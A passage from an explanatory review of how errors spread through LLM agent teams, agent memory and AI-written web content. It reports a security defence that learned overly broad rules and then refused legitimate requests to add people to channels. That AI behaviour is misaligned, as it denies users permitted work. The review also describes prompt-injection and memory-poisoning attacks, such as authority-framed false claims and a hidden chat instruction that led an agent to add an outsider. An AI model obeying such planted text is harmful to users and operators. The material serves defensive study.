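There has been little testing of whether the condition can identify a group in which an error will die out. Xie and colleagues found that it was met in every undefended supervisor-and-workers or all-to-all team they fitted, and the error spread in all of them, though in one it reached less than half of the agents or final results. The condition was also met in teams protected by a message filter, where only 4% to 18% of agents ended up infected. For one of those teams, the fitted model predicts growth of 15% a round. At that rate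 a claim's spread takes five rounds to double, and a short task may end first. The model therefore cannot show whether the filter would contain an error in a system that runs for weeks. Xie and colleagues call their index "a theoretical heuristic".

The model also treats only the error as contagious. If one agent finds the supplier's price list and tells the others, the correction can travel along the same links as the claim did. The model can represent this only through δ, a constant that is the same for every agent whether or not anyone has found the list.

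### A false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested a meaningful claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They planted it in the standing instructions of the agent that acted first in each team. They used six popular frameworks, which are software kits for building agent teams, with three or four agents per team. LangChain and MetaGPT ran as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI as a supervisor with workers, and AutoGen and CAMEL as a shared conversation.

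In five of the six frameworks, the notice reached every agent in every run. In LangChain, it reached 89.2% of agents on average. The notice spread one agent at a time in chains, to all the workers once a supervisor had it, and throughout shared conversations within about three messages. Most of the teams included a reviewer or a quality checker, which made no visible difference.

The experiment's design favored the spread of the error. The notice was in the first agent's standing instructions, the text that developers train models to obey most readily, so that agent had little freedom to reject it. The reviewers knew nothing else about the data source, so they had nothing to compare the notice with. The count is also generous, since it includes every agent that didn't reject the notice, even one that passed it along without building on it. The results show that an authoritative, uncontradicted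 claim can spread through a whole team with almost no loss, but not how often an ordinary slip in the middle of a task would spread as far.

### Where the error enters

In a team with a supervisor, an error spread far more when it started with the supervisor than with a worker. When Xie and colleagues planted the error with the supervisor, the infection rate was 100% in both CrewAI and LangGraph. When they planted it with a worker, the rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A supervisor's message goes to everyone, whereas a worker's claim has to get past the supervisor before anyone else sees it.

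The network's shape explains only part of this gap. In the model, a claim that starts with the supervisor of three workers has an early advantage of √3 (about 1.7 times) over one that starts with a worker, but the measured ratios are 6.3 and 10.3. They are probably higher because β differs by direction. Workers treat a supervisor's message as an instruction, while a supervisor treats a worker's message as a report to assess. If the percentages are average shares of a four-agent team, the affected worker must often have failed to use the claim, since one worker is 25% of the team. In LangGraph, a worker acts only when the supervisor calls on it, so some of the planted errors may never have been read.

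Xie and colleagues also examined the timing of corrections. The agents had accumulated 1.0 rounds' worth of contaminated text before a correction at the second step of a task, 2.9 before one at the fourth step, and 3.9 before one at the sixth. The researchers interpret this as "consensus inertia", a growing resistance to correction. Such resistance is plausible, since by the sixth step a design, some code and a set of tests may all rest on the false notice and agree with one another. But the measurement covers only the text that had built up before each correction, which increases with delay almost by definition. It shows that later corrections leave more to clean up, but it doesn't record whether they failed.

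### How the claim is presented

In further experiments, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim through ordinary messages and checked whether it ended up in the team's final result. They ran each combination of framework, task type and wording 60 times. When they stated the claim plainly, the final result was wrong in close to 0% of runs in most settings. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, at 46.7%. When they presented the claim as company policy or as something an administrator had already verified, it reached the final result in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks, and in 32% to 52% of runs in the sixth, CrewAI.

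The teams and the links between them were the same in both cases, so ρ did not change. Only the agents' willingness to accept the claim changed, and that took several teams from almost complete resistance to almost complete failure. Neither a diagram of who reads whom nor the general shape of a team is enough to predict which will happen. CrewAI and LangGraph, for example, both have a supervisor and workers, but their failure rates under the same wording differed by a factor of two or three.

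The finding also matters for accidental errors. Nobody words them to persuade, but some look approved because of where they appear. A wrong figure in a chat message resembles the plain insertion, and a team may well discard it. The summary of the supplier's notice, however, had been saved in a company knowledge base, which gave it roughly the authority that the attackers in these experiments had to invent.

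### Chains that reduce errors

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors tend to shrink as text passes along a chain of models. The researchers had two or three models take turns writing about one of ten subjects, such as photosynthesis, vaccines or the Roman Empire. Each model after the first saw the original request and everything the earlier models had written. The researchers split the 1,250 responses into single claims, compared the claims with reference facts, and also asked a language model to judge them. They combined the results into a hallucination score from 0 (fully supported) to 1.

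The average score fell from 0.422 for the first model to 0.272 for the last across 250 three-model chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 across 250 two-model chains. Jamshidi and colleagues tracked individual claims from one response to the next and classed 54.6% of the transitions as corrections or weakenings and 7.3% as amplifications.

These averages overstate the case for correction, because the models always wrote in the same order in the main benchmark. In the published figures, LLaMA-3-70B's average score is identical to the average for the third position, 0.272413, and GPT-5.3's is identical to the average for the first. GPT-5.3 therefore always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The fall in the score could partly reflect how LLaMA writes, regardless of what it received. A comparison in which a model revised its own answer avoids that problem and points to a smaller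 improvement, with a score of 0.371, compared with 0.418 for a single answer without revision.

Factual accuracy also fell slightly in the three-model chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. Hallucination scores and accuracy can fall together when later models remove detail. Another 15.2% of the transitions were deletions or overcorrections. In an overcorrection, a model spoiled or needlessly removed a true claim. If a model changes a sentence about a valve's discontinuation date to "some products may change", the next reader no longer sees the date, whether it was true or false.

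A model can notice a mistake about photosynthesis without looking anything up, because it has learned about photosynthesis from thousands of other texts. No model has learned where one company's data source is, so a false notice about it, like the planted one, doesn't conflict with anything the model has learned.

Jamshidi and colleagues also give a formula for the total amount of error, to which each agent can add, whereas the epidemic model tracks a single claim, which may vanish. If every agent passes on 60% of the error score it receives and adds 0.1 of its own, the score levels off at 0.1/(1 − 0.6), or 0.25, as the chain grows. A group can therefore correct most of the error it inherits and still never produce error-free text, because each agent adds more.

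### Estimating the risk that an agent inherits

A method for judging finished runs has to allow for both the spread and the correction of errors. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three possible outcomes when one agent reads another's output: it can adopt a mistake, correct a mistake, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Any account in which errors only come from upstream omits the third.

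The method estimates the probability that each agent in a completed run gave a wrong answer. It starts with signs of uncertainty in the agent's own output. Then, for each exchange in which the agent read a colleague's message, it assigns one number for how the exchange changes the agent's risk of error if the colleague was right, and another for how it does so if the colleague was wrong. Because nobody knows whether the colleague was right, the method averages the two numbers, weighted by the colleague's own estimated risk. It works through the team in order, so an early agent's estimated risk affects the estimates for later ones.

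Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's own output suggests a 20% risk of error (odds of 1 to 4), and that the agent has copied a colleague's answer. The method subtracts 1 from the agent's log-odds of error if the colleague was right and adds 2 if the colleague was wrong. If the colleague's estimated risk is 30%, the average adjustment is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1, and the agent's risk becomes 18%. If the colleague's risk is 80%, the adjustment is +1.4 and the agent's risk becomes 50%. If the agent had visibly found and fixed a mistake, the adjustment for a wrong colleague could have been negative, and a doubtful source would not have raised the agent's risk.

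Ganguly and colleagues tested this on teams of four small Qwen3 models that answered school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and questions about web content. The agents worked in a chain, in a group where each agent read the output of all earlier ones, or as specialists who reported to a summariser. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

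Using the exchanges raised the score by about 0.05 on average over a method that used only the last agent's own work. It helped in 46 of 54 comparisons on the mathematics and medical questions. In the chains, carrying risk forward from earlier agents raised the average from 0.631 to 0.655. The history of an answer therefore helps predict whether it is wrong, but more distant steps added little. With the smallest model on medical questions, the method did little better than guessing.

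The results also leave open how much modeling correction helps. An older method, PropUQ-MAS, assumes that a riskier source can never make its reader safer, yet it scored higher than the newer one in nine of the 18 comparisons on mathematics and medical questions with the largest model (4 billion parameters). Ganguly and colleagues caution that the effects their method learns are predictive associations and may not be causal. Their method also needs the reader's finished output, so it can flag a result for review but cannot stop an agent from adopting a claim.

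### What tips the balance

The experiments differ in too many ways to give a single rate of spread, but their results are fairly consistent with the idea that spread depends mainly on whether an agent can compare a claim with something else. Chains reduced errors on familiar subjects, but agents accepted the planted notice about a data source without resistance. Duan and colleagues' agents often recovered, and they could see their mistakes on the next screen. In the model, independent evidence lowers β when an agent uses it before adopting a claim and raises δ when an agent uses it afterwards.

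Agents are less likely to check a claim that appears to be approved, even when they could. Plain false claims mostly failed in the same teams, and on the same kinds of task, where false claims that looked approved succeeded. That is hard to explain if the agents had no way to resist false claims.

Adding agents does not in itself stop an error from spreading, since agents that only read one another's reports add no evidence. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) write in *When collaboration fails* that earlier studies found coordinated models tend to be more accurate than single ones, but that this benefit depends on every participant being honest. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, doubts that the benefit extends to all tasks even when the agents are honest. Citing Silo-Bench, a test of what coordination can and cannot fix, Meiklejohn argues that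 debate does not reliably improve results when a task requires agents to combine separate pieces of information.

Network shape matters most once agents are willing to accept a claim, because it then determines how many agents the claim can reach, how fast it spreads and whether it can come back. An error that starts with a supervisor or in a shared conversation can reach every agent in a few steps, while one that starts with a worker may not spread at all.

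### The "87% in four hours" figure

Articles about agent security often state, without a usable source, that a single compromised agent corrupted 87% of a system's later decisions within four hours. If someone had measured this, it would be the best-known data point on how fast a cascade spreads.

Stellar Cyber's *Top Agentic AI Security Threats in Late 2026* attributes the 87% figure to simulated systems and credits "Galileo AI research (December 2026)", with no title or link. The page already gave that date in August 2026. Rotalabs dates the Galileo simulation to December 2025, which suggests that someone changed the year when updating the Stellar Cyber page. CyborgNinja1's *87% Compromised in 4 Hours* instead credits Obsidian Security, as cited by Vectra AI. Intelligibberish's *Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail Up to 87% of the Time* (2026) doesn't mention the simulation and states as a general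 fact that a cascading failure can do this.

Galileo, which sells tools for monitoring agents, did publish an article about cascading errors on 21 December 2025. That article, *Why Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail and How to Prevent Cascading Errors* (Wells, 2025), describes no simulation with a compromised agent and gives no figure for four hours. It does report that multi-agent systems failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time across 1,642 recorded runs. Those numbers probably come from MAST, a study of more than 1,600 runs in seven frameworks that Meiklejohn also discusses. Someone may have rounded 86.7% to 87% and attached it to a different claim, although nothing proves this. The two figures measure different things, since a system can fail a task for many reasons without any agent passing an error to another.

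Rapid spread is plausible. Microsoft reports that failures spread quickly among agents in its simulated marketplace experiments, and the planted notice in Xie and colleagues' tests filled a shared conversation within about three messages. But "four hours" is meaningless unless we know how many agents there were, how often they exchanged messages and what counted as a corrupted decision. Agents would complete 240 rounds in that time if they exchanged messages every minute, but only four if they did so hourly.

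## What happens when an AI application stores its own mistakes?

In the experiments on agent teams, an error could last only as long as the task. An application that saves an error can repeat it months later, in a different task and for a different user.

### The memory cycle

An application with memory writes a record of something it has read or done, and stores it beside older records or merges it with them. When a new request arrives, the application retrieves some of these records, the model uses them to answer, and the answer becomes material for another record. This creates a feedback loop in which one wrong record can affect the next.

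*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways agents write to memory. An agent may follow an instruction in a text to save something, or follow standing instructions to keep whatever seems useful. Some applications summarise a conversation that has grown too long for the model's input and save the summary. Others turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, which affects later work most directly because the agent follows its steps. Dash and colleagues note that there is typically no check between the decision to save a record and its storage.

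The valve summary shows how an error can outlast its origins. Ending the mail assistant's session clears the model's input but doesn't change the knowledge base. If the employee who received the supplier's notice leaves the company, colleagues will still retrieve the summary. Deleting the email doesn't change the summary either, because the summary is a separate text.

Without the original document, the application also has no way to notice the error. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), researchers altered an agent's notes at different points in tasks that it had otherwise completed successfully. When they changed the plan just after the agent wrote it, the agent followed the altered plan to the end. It often noticed changes made midway through a task. But when the application had cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input, the agent never recovered from an altered fact, because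 it had nothing to compare the fact with. The researchers describe these behaviors but don't give rates.

Merging can help an application notice bad material, but mainly material that looks bad. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested an agent that rewrites its notes overnight. When researchers replaced parts of its past conversations with unrelated text from *Moby-Dick*, at a 40% level of corruption, the agent's memory of one history contained 112 notes marking content as corrupted, though nobody had asked for them. When they changed details instead, at the same level, it contained one such note. For some questions, the researchers had corrupted some copies of the answer and left at least one intact. The agent answered 79% of these correctly when the corrupted copies were random text, but only 40% when they contained plausible wrong details.

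A stored mistake may also return after it is corrected. *KEEPER* (2026), which studies memory that a model repeatedly rewrites, tracks false claims that return this way separately from those that persist.

### Agents that copy their past work

The best evidence on accidental errors comes from *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The study covered three agents that store finished tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path, and the third classified attacks on networks of connected devices. All three mostly used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

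The agents showed what Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to closely resemble the stored output. This helps if the stored work is correct and otherwise repeats the mistake. The researchers gave each agent a starting set of examples and compared four rules for adding to it:

| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
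|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The percentages are success rates over the whole run. Two of the agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they added nothing. Storing only what a language model approved nearly doubled accuracy on hospital records, but the driving agent still did worse than it had with only its starting memory. The strictest rule is a best case because it requires the correct answer, and an application that already had the answer would rarely need the agent.

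To isolate the effect of stored errors, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced its past outputs with correct ones. The original agent did worse than this error-free version, and the gap widened over time when the agent stored everything or relied on a language model's approval. Under the strictest rule the gap closed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the original agent did slightly better than the error-free version.

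Deleting records that had led to poor results helped only when the judge of those results was reliable. When results were checked against correct answers, deletion raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged them instead, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. Xiong and colleagues explain that a language model can misjudge the quality of past work and remove useful examples. *StateWise* (2026) reports that removing a single wrong record reduced the harm from that record but left the agent without information it needed.

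### When a store fills up with errors

Suppose the manufacturer's help agent writes each new knowledge-base entry after reading five stored ones, chosen at random. It makes a mistake of its own in 2% of entries. It also inherits an error from each wrong entry it reads with probability *r*, and nobody corrects anything. If a share *p* of the stored entries is wrong, the probability that the next one is wrong is

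*q*(*p*) = 1 − 0.98 × (1 − *rp*)⁵

Here *rp* is the chance that one of the five entries is wrong and passes its error on. The new entry is correct only if this happens with none of the five and the agent adds no mistake of its own. The share stops changing when new entries are wrong exactly as often as stored ones, so that *q*(*p*) = *p*. Solving this equation gives the following values:

| *r* | 5*r* | Share of wrong entries in the long run |
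|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 4% |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 7% |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 21% |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 49% |
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 70% |

Tripling *r* raises the share of wrong entries about eighteenfold. To see why, suppose *p* is small. The five entries pass on an error with a probability of about 5*rp*. If 5*r* is below 1, this is less than *p*, so inherited errors alone would gradually die out, and only the agent's fresh mistakes keep the share up. It settles near 0.02/(1 − 5*r*), which is 4% when *r* is 0.1. If 5*r* is above 1, new entries inherit errors more often than stored ones contain them, so the share grows even if the agent makes no more mistakes of its own. Growth stops only when wrong entries are so common that a new entry often inherits several errors, which makes it no more wrong than inheriting one.

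The threshold is therefore 5*r* = 1, or *r* = 0.2. It resembles the condition for agent teams, with stored entries in place of agents. The table shows a steep rise instead of a jump because the agent also makes its own errors 2% of the time. An agent that read ten entries each time would reach the threshold at *r* = 0.1, provided the extra entries did not make it rely less on each one.

A store that keeps every entry approaches these values slowly, because old correct entries dilute new wrong ones. If it starts with 1,000 correct entries and *r* is 0.3, about 8% are wrong when it reaches 10,000 entries and about 24% at 100,000. Someone who audits the store early could find 8% wrong and see no sign that the share is heading for 70%.

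Regular correction raises the threshold. If a check corrects a fraction *c* of wrong entries before the agent uses them, the condition becomes 5*r*(1 − *c*) = 1. At *r* = 0.3, correcting half of the wrong entries lowers the long-run share from 70% to 3.6%. Later audits can do the same if they keep pace with the store's growth. Fixing 1% of the wrong entries each time the store grows by 1% also lowers the share to 3.6%.

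How long a stored error lasts depends on how often a check finds it. *RoMeRL* (2026) proves that when an agent keeps updating its memory and each update has at least a probability λ of correcting an error, the error lasts at most 1/λ updates on average, which is ten updates when λ is 10%.

### How the calculation compares with measurements

In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues measured a counterpart of 5*r* in an agent that turned questions into database queries, graded its own answers and stored them with the grades. The agent's error rate rose by about 0.38 percentage points for each one-point rise in the share of its trusted memories that were wrong. If the agent approved right and wrong answers equally often, the threshold at which errors take over would be 1, as in the calculation. The agent was well below that, so its error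 rate would settle at 1/(1 − 0.38), or about 1.6, times the rate without inheritance.

Its grades were still a weak safeguard. In separate tests on factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The researchers judged correctness somewhat differently for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Asking several models to re-grade Haiku's stored answers helped little because the models' mistakes overlapped, a case of common-cause failure. When all three GPT-5.4 judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Verdicts from a verifier that looked up outside evidence had a correlation of 0.76 with the truth, compared with 0.29 for the best single judge.

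*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a store that, like the invented knowledge base, never loses a record. At each of 150 steps, a model read eight randomly chosen records, answered a question about an invented company and saved its answer. In the main test, nine of the ten starting records gave the same wrong number. According to the theory, the threshold for a model that reads *k* records is a copying probability of 1/*k*, which matches *r* = 1/5 for five. In 353 of 360 further runs with real facts, the model's side of the threshold alone correctly predicted whether the share of false records would rise or fall.

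Most runs ended with records that were nearly all true or nearly all false, a split that the calculation's averages hide. Only 3.6% of 220 runs ended with a false share between 31% and 51%. In two runs of the same model, seven of the first eight records it read were false. In one run, the model answered correctly anyway and then wrote the truth 148 times out of 150, while in the other it copied the falsehood and wrote it 146 times. A knowledge base that is 70% wrong may therefore contain some topics that are almost entirely wrong and others that are almost entirely right, and a spot check of the accurate topics would miss the problem.

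Correcting early worked better than correcting late. Chen and colleagues inserted 15 true records into each run. The store ended up mostly false in 20% of runs when the true records came first, 33% when they were evenly spaced and 40% when they came last. Without them the rate was 47%, but it was 79% in a later, larger set of runs, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The ranking was the same in the larger set.

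A rule that admitted only answers matching the majority of stored records rejected corrections when the majority was false, leaving every model with a store that was 99.3% false. The same rule did no harm when the store started out mostly correct.

The least realistic assumption in both the experiment and the calculation is that applications read entries at random, when they usually search for entries similar to the request. When Chen and colleagues used such a search, stores that started 10% false ended up mostly false in 3% of runs, compared with 53% under random reading. Stores that started 90% false always stayed mostly false. The search kept returning the same few records, so whichever version it found first tended to dominate. The calculation may overstate the danger to a mostly correct knowledge base and understate how persistent an error can be on a topic where most entries are already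 false.

### Deliberate contamination

An attacker needs to get text into an application's memory only once, because the application itself retrieves it later. Dash and colleagues tested this with 3,240 cases in which outside material, such as a web page or an email, contained text meant to enter an agent's memory. They used two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

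The planted content entered memory in 34% of cases with OpenClaw and 67% with Hermes. Once stored, it influenced a later session in 17% and 65% of cases, respectively. Overall, it both entered memory and influenced a later session in roughly 5% of cases with OpenClaw and 43% with Hermes, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the systems around it. Hermes saves more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent searches for it. Hermes's two behaviors also make memory useful on long projects. *AgentCanary* (2026), which tests agents in working software environments, also reports that many agents treat retrieved memory as inherently trustworthy.

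Checking each record before storing it stops many attacks but misses records that become harmful only later. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases of three kinds. In the simplest kind, a single record was openly false. In the second, several records were harmless separately but misleading together. In the third, a record had no effect until a particular situation arose. Without defences, the models gave the attacker's intended response in 62.6% of cases on average, and GPT-5 did worst at 66.9%.

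Checking records for consistency as they were stored cut the success rate for single false records from 45% to 5%. The rate fell from 52% to 23% for combined records and from 77% to 28% for dormant ones. Combined records can also lead to honest mistakes. "The supplier is replacing its blue parts" and "the brass valve has a blue handle" could both be true, but an agent that retrieves them together might wrongly conclude that the whole valve is being discontinued.

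In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted text over longer periods. They built 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks each and ran them with five openly available memory systems. A single tool result early in each sequence contained the planted text. When GPT-5.6 Luna worked through sequences in one subject area, the planted text changed its behaviour in 8% to 21% of later tasks, or in 9% to 46% when the researchers had tuned the text to the memory system.

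Yang and colleagues separated persistence, in which the agent retrieves the original bad record, from propagation, in which it retrieves a record that a later session wrote or altered. With the untuned text, 18% to 40% of the contaminated retrievals included such a later record. Deleting the original would not have removed these later records. The figure could be higher in some products, because the researchers excluded retrieved memories from what each session saved, which removed one way for errors to be copied.

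The planted text had much less effect when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, mainly because the agent retrieved it less often. Under those conditions, it influenced between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks. But over a long sequence of tasks, it still changed the agent's behaviour at least once in 45% of runs in the worst-affected system.

### A defence that learns to refuse

Some defences have their own memory. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) examines what an agent has done and writes a security rule for later use when it finds harm. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) shows that a rule learned from a real attack can be too broad.

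An instruction hidden in a workplace chat told an agent to add an outsider to a private channel, and the agent did. SED correctly recognised the harm. It should have learned to ignore membership changes requested by untrusted text, but it often learned to distrust membership changes in general. In those cases it left out the condition that the request came from untrusted text, much as the mail assistant left out the blue handle.

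An agent using Nvidia's Nemotron model completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people before this episode, but only 18 of 50 afterwards. It still performed unrelated tasks and blocked all 60 repeat attacks, so a security test alone would not have detected the problem. In a second batch of runs, the success rate after the attack was 52% instead of 36%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the agent refused at least one legitimate request in every run of both batches.

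The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 did not, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. But the same failure can begin without an attacker. SED's judge sometimes classified legitimate actions, such as adding an internal colleague, as harmful, and the resulting rules restricted later work. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

Showing SED a similar legitimate request alongside the attack raised the success rate to 82%. Testing each new rule on automatically generated legitimate requests instead raised it to 88%. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the first method reached 72% and the second 60%, so neither is clearly better. The agent still refused some legitimate requests even when the rule contained the right exception, because it applied the rule too cautiously.

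### Benefits, and how far the tests resemble products

Memory can be useful even when it contains errors. Asadolahi and colleagues' agent answered 52.4% of the database questions correctly without memory and 54.0% with its self-graded memory. When they lowered the grades of entries that an independent signal flagged as doubtful, accuracy rose to 56.9%. Xiong and colleagues' hospital agent gained much more from selective storage, but the driving agent lost accuracy under every rule except the strictest. These results favour keeping memory where something outside the model can confirm what goes into it, such as a query that runs or a supplier's price list. They give little support to storing everything and relying on the model to separate good entries from bad ones later.

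The attack benchmarks are better for comparing designs than for predicting how often a product will fail. Gao and colleagues started with 12,760 candidate cases and kept those that reviewers found realistic and harmful, that had clearly different right and wrong outcomes, and that met other criteria. Their 62.6% is therefore an average over selected attacks and a poor guide to how often an ordinary user's memory goes wrong. In several of Dash and colleagues' settings, including email and web browsing, the agent received the planted text in a labelled block with a warning that it was untrusted, instead of finding it with a tool. Yang and colleagues' tests are the closest to everyday use because they used real memory systems and long histories, but the offices and banks in them were simulated.

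Dash and colleagues also cite real-world incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, so the weakness also exists outside test systems. But none of these studies measures what share of a deployed product's memory entries are wrong, or how often its agent copies them. Without those two numbers, nobody can tell which row of the knowledge-base table a given product resembles.

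## What happens when AI-written material returns through search or training?

The public web has no single owner who can search it and delete material from it, as the owner of an agent's memory can. When a company publishes an article that a model wrote, a search engine may index it, and another model may retrieve it as evidence for an answer that somebody then publishes. Developers may also collect the article as training data. The article can affect other models' answers through search as soon as a search engine finds it, but it can't affect them through training until at least the next model comes out.

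### The share of AI text online

About 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The study sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive that AI developers use heavily for training. The share was close to zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

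AI text is spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues found it on 33% of English-only pages and 17% of pages with no English. The share was about 30% on .com sites and 6% on .gov and .edu sites. They also ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites that link to it. AI text appeared on 12% of pages in the best-linked group and 28% in the worst-linked one. If well-linked sites get more readers, people see AI text on a smaller share of the pages they visit than the overall 24%.

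Other estimates of the AI-written share range from a tenth to a half, largely because they cover different sets of pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) put the share at roughly 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) reports that AI has written about half of new English articles since early 2025, with no further rise. Search Engine Journal attributes most of the gap between the lowest and highest figures to the samples, since one includes forums and home pages and the other only articles. The AI-written share of the whole web could still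 rise while the share of new articles stays level, because many existing pages date from before 2022.

Differences between the samples do not so easily explain why Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 33% of English pages while Bestvater and colleagues found it on 10%. Both teams used the free detector Open Pangram. But Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 42% of the total, and corrected for AI text that the detector missed. If the short pages held no AI text and the detector missed 28% of the AI pages among the rest, their 33% would mean that it flagged about 14% of all English pages, which is closer to 10% but still higher. The teams also chose the detector's cut-off in different ways.

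### How far to trust the detectors

AI-text detectors infer authorship from how a text is written, so they can mistake human writing for AI writing. To measure false alarms, Visokay and colleagues ran the detector Open Pangram on web pages from before 2022, when language models had written almost nothing on the web. They had set it to flag 1% of human text in a test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. They suspect that it often flagged pages because of the site's template rather than the prose. It detected about 72% of fully AI-written text in English and 36% in other languages.

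Those error rates make a single flag weak evidence wherever AI text is rare. If 60 of 1,000 pages contain AI text, a detector that catches 72% of them and wrongly flags 4.5% of the others will flag about 43 AI pages and 42 human ones. Visokay and colleagues avoid this problem by correcting the totals for the known error rates, so they can estimate how many pages contain AI text but not identify which ones. People still act on single flags. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

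Some commercial detectors make far fewer false alarms. Pangram 4, a paid product from the company behind Open Pangram, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. It also caught 71% of non-English AI text, compared with 36% for the free version. But the two tend to miss the same AI documents, so agreement between them adds little evidence. A high agreement rate can also mislead because most pages are plainly human, and two detectors would agree on most of them by chance. In the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Open Pangram and an earlier commercial version agreed on 96% of pages, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect.

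### AI-written pages in search results

Chatbots already cite many AI-written pages. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT cited when answering about 1,000 questions. A commercial detector classed 38.9% of the cited pages as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Most of the questions asked for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city. For the other questions, the detector classed 27.5% of the cited pages this way in June.

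Druck and Smith work at Graphite, which sells services that help companies appear in search results and AI answers. Three months earlier, Graphite had written that AI-generated articles "largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT", citing an older study of its own. That is hard to reconcile with the later count, though the later count includes pages that AI wrote only in part, which may explain some of the difference.

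In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), of the South Korean search company NAVER, tested what happens to search results as AI-written pages multiply. They used Google to collect ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions with known answers. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote 20 articles per question by merging random selections of those pages, with instructions to write like a search-optimisation specialist. The researchers added the articles to the original pages one at a time, until AI had written 67% of the documents for each question. At each stage, a ranker chose the top ten documents, and GPT-5-nano answered the question from them.

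They ran the test with two rankers. One was BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by how well their words match the query, and the other was GPT-5-nano itself. They then repeated everything with misleading articles, in which a model had replaced facts with plausible false ones. These were the results once AI had written 67% of the documents:

| Articles and ranker | AI share of top ten | AI share of citations | Correct answers, before and after |
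|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, BM25 | 81% | 87% | 68.2%, 67.7% |
| Merged, language model | 80% | 82% | 68.4%, 70.2% |
| Misleading, BM25 | 19% | 0.5% | 68.2%, 65.6% |
| Misleading, language model | 0.1% | 0% | 68.4%, 67.9% |

Both rankers favoured the merged AI articles. With BM25, the top ten held on average about 8 of the 20 AI articles and 2 of the 10 original pages, so an AI article was about twice as likely to appear as an original. BM25 probably favoured the AI articles because the model that wrote them was told to include distinctive keywords from the original pages, not because of the model's style, which BM25 cannot detect.

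Answers stayed about as accurate as before because the merged articles often contained the correct answer. A judge model found it in 67% of them, compared with 52% of the original pages. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy" because an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice that most of the evidence had changed. Their experiment covers only part of the loop, though. Every merged article drew on the original pages, and none on another AI article or the system's own answers, so mistakes could not build up from one generation to the next.

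The misleading articles ranked much lower, even under BM25, which does not assess whether a statement is true. They must therefore have matched the questions less well, perhaps because the model wrote them without seeing the original pages. The language model may have rejected them partly because of this poorer match. The experiment does not show how an article would rank if it fit the question well but got one detail wrong, such as a trade-news item wrongly saying that a supplier is discontinuing a valve in every colour.

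### When a model retrieves its own answers

Druck and Smith simulated the full search loop. They gave a model a question and the pages that a commercial AI system had cited in answering it, and had the model answer ten times. The model then expanded some of its answers into online articles without changing their substance, and the articles became sources for the next round of ten answers. The simulations differed in how the articles entered:

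- In Replace All, new articles replaced every source in each round, for ten rounds.
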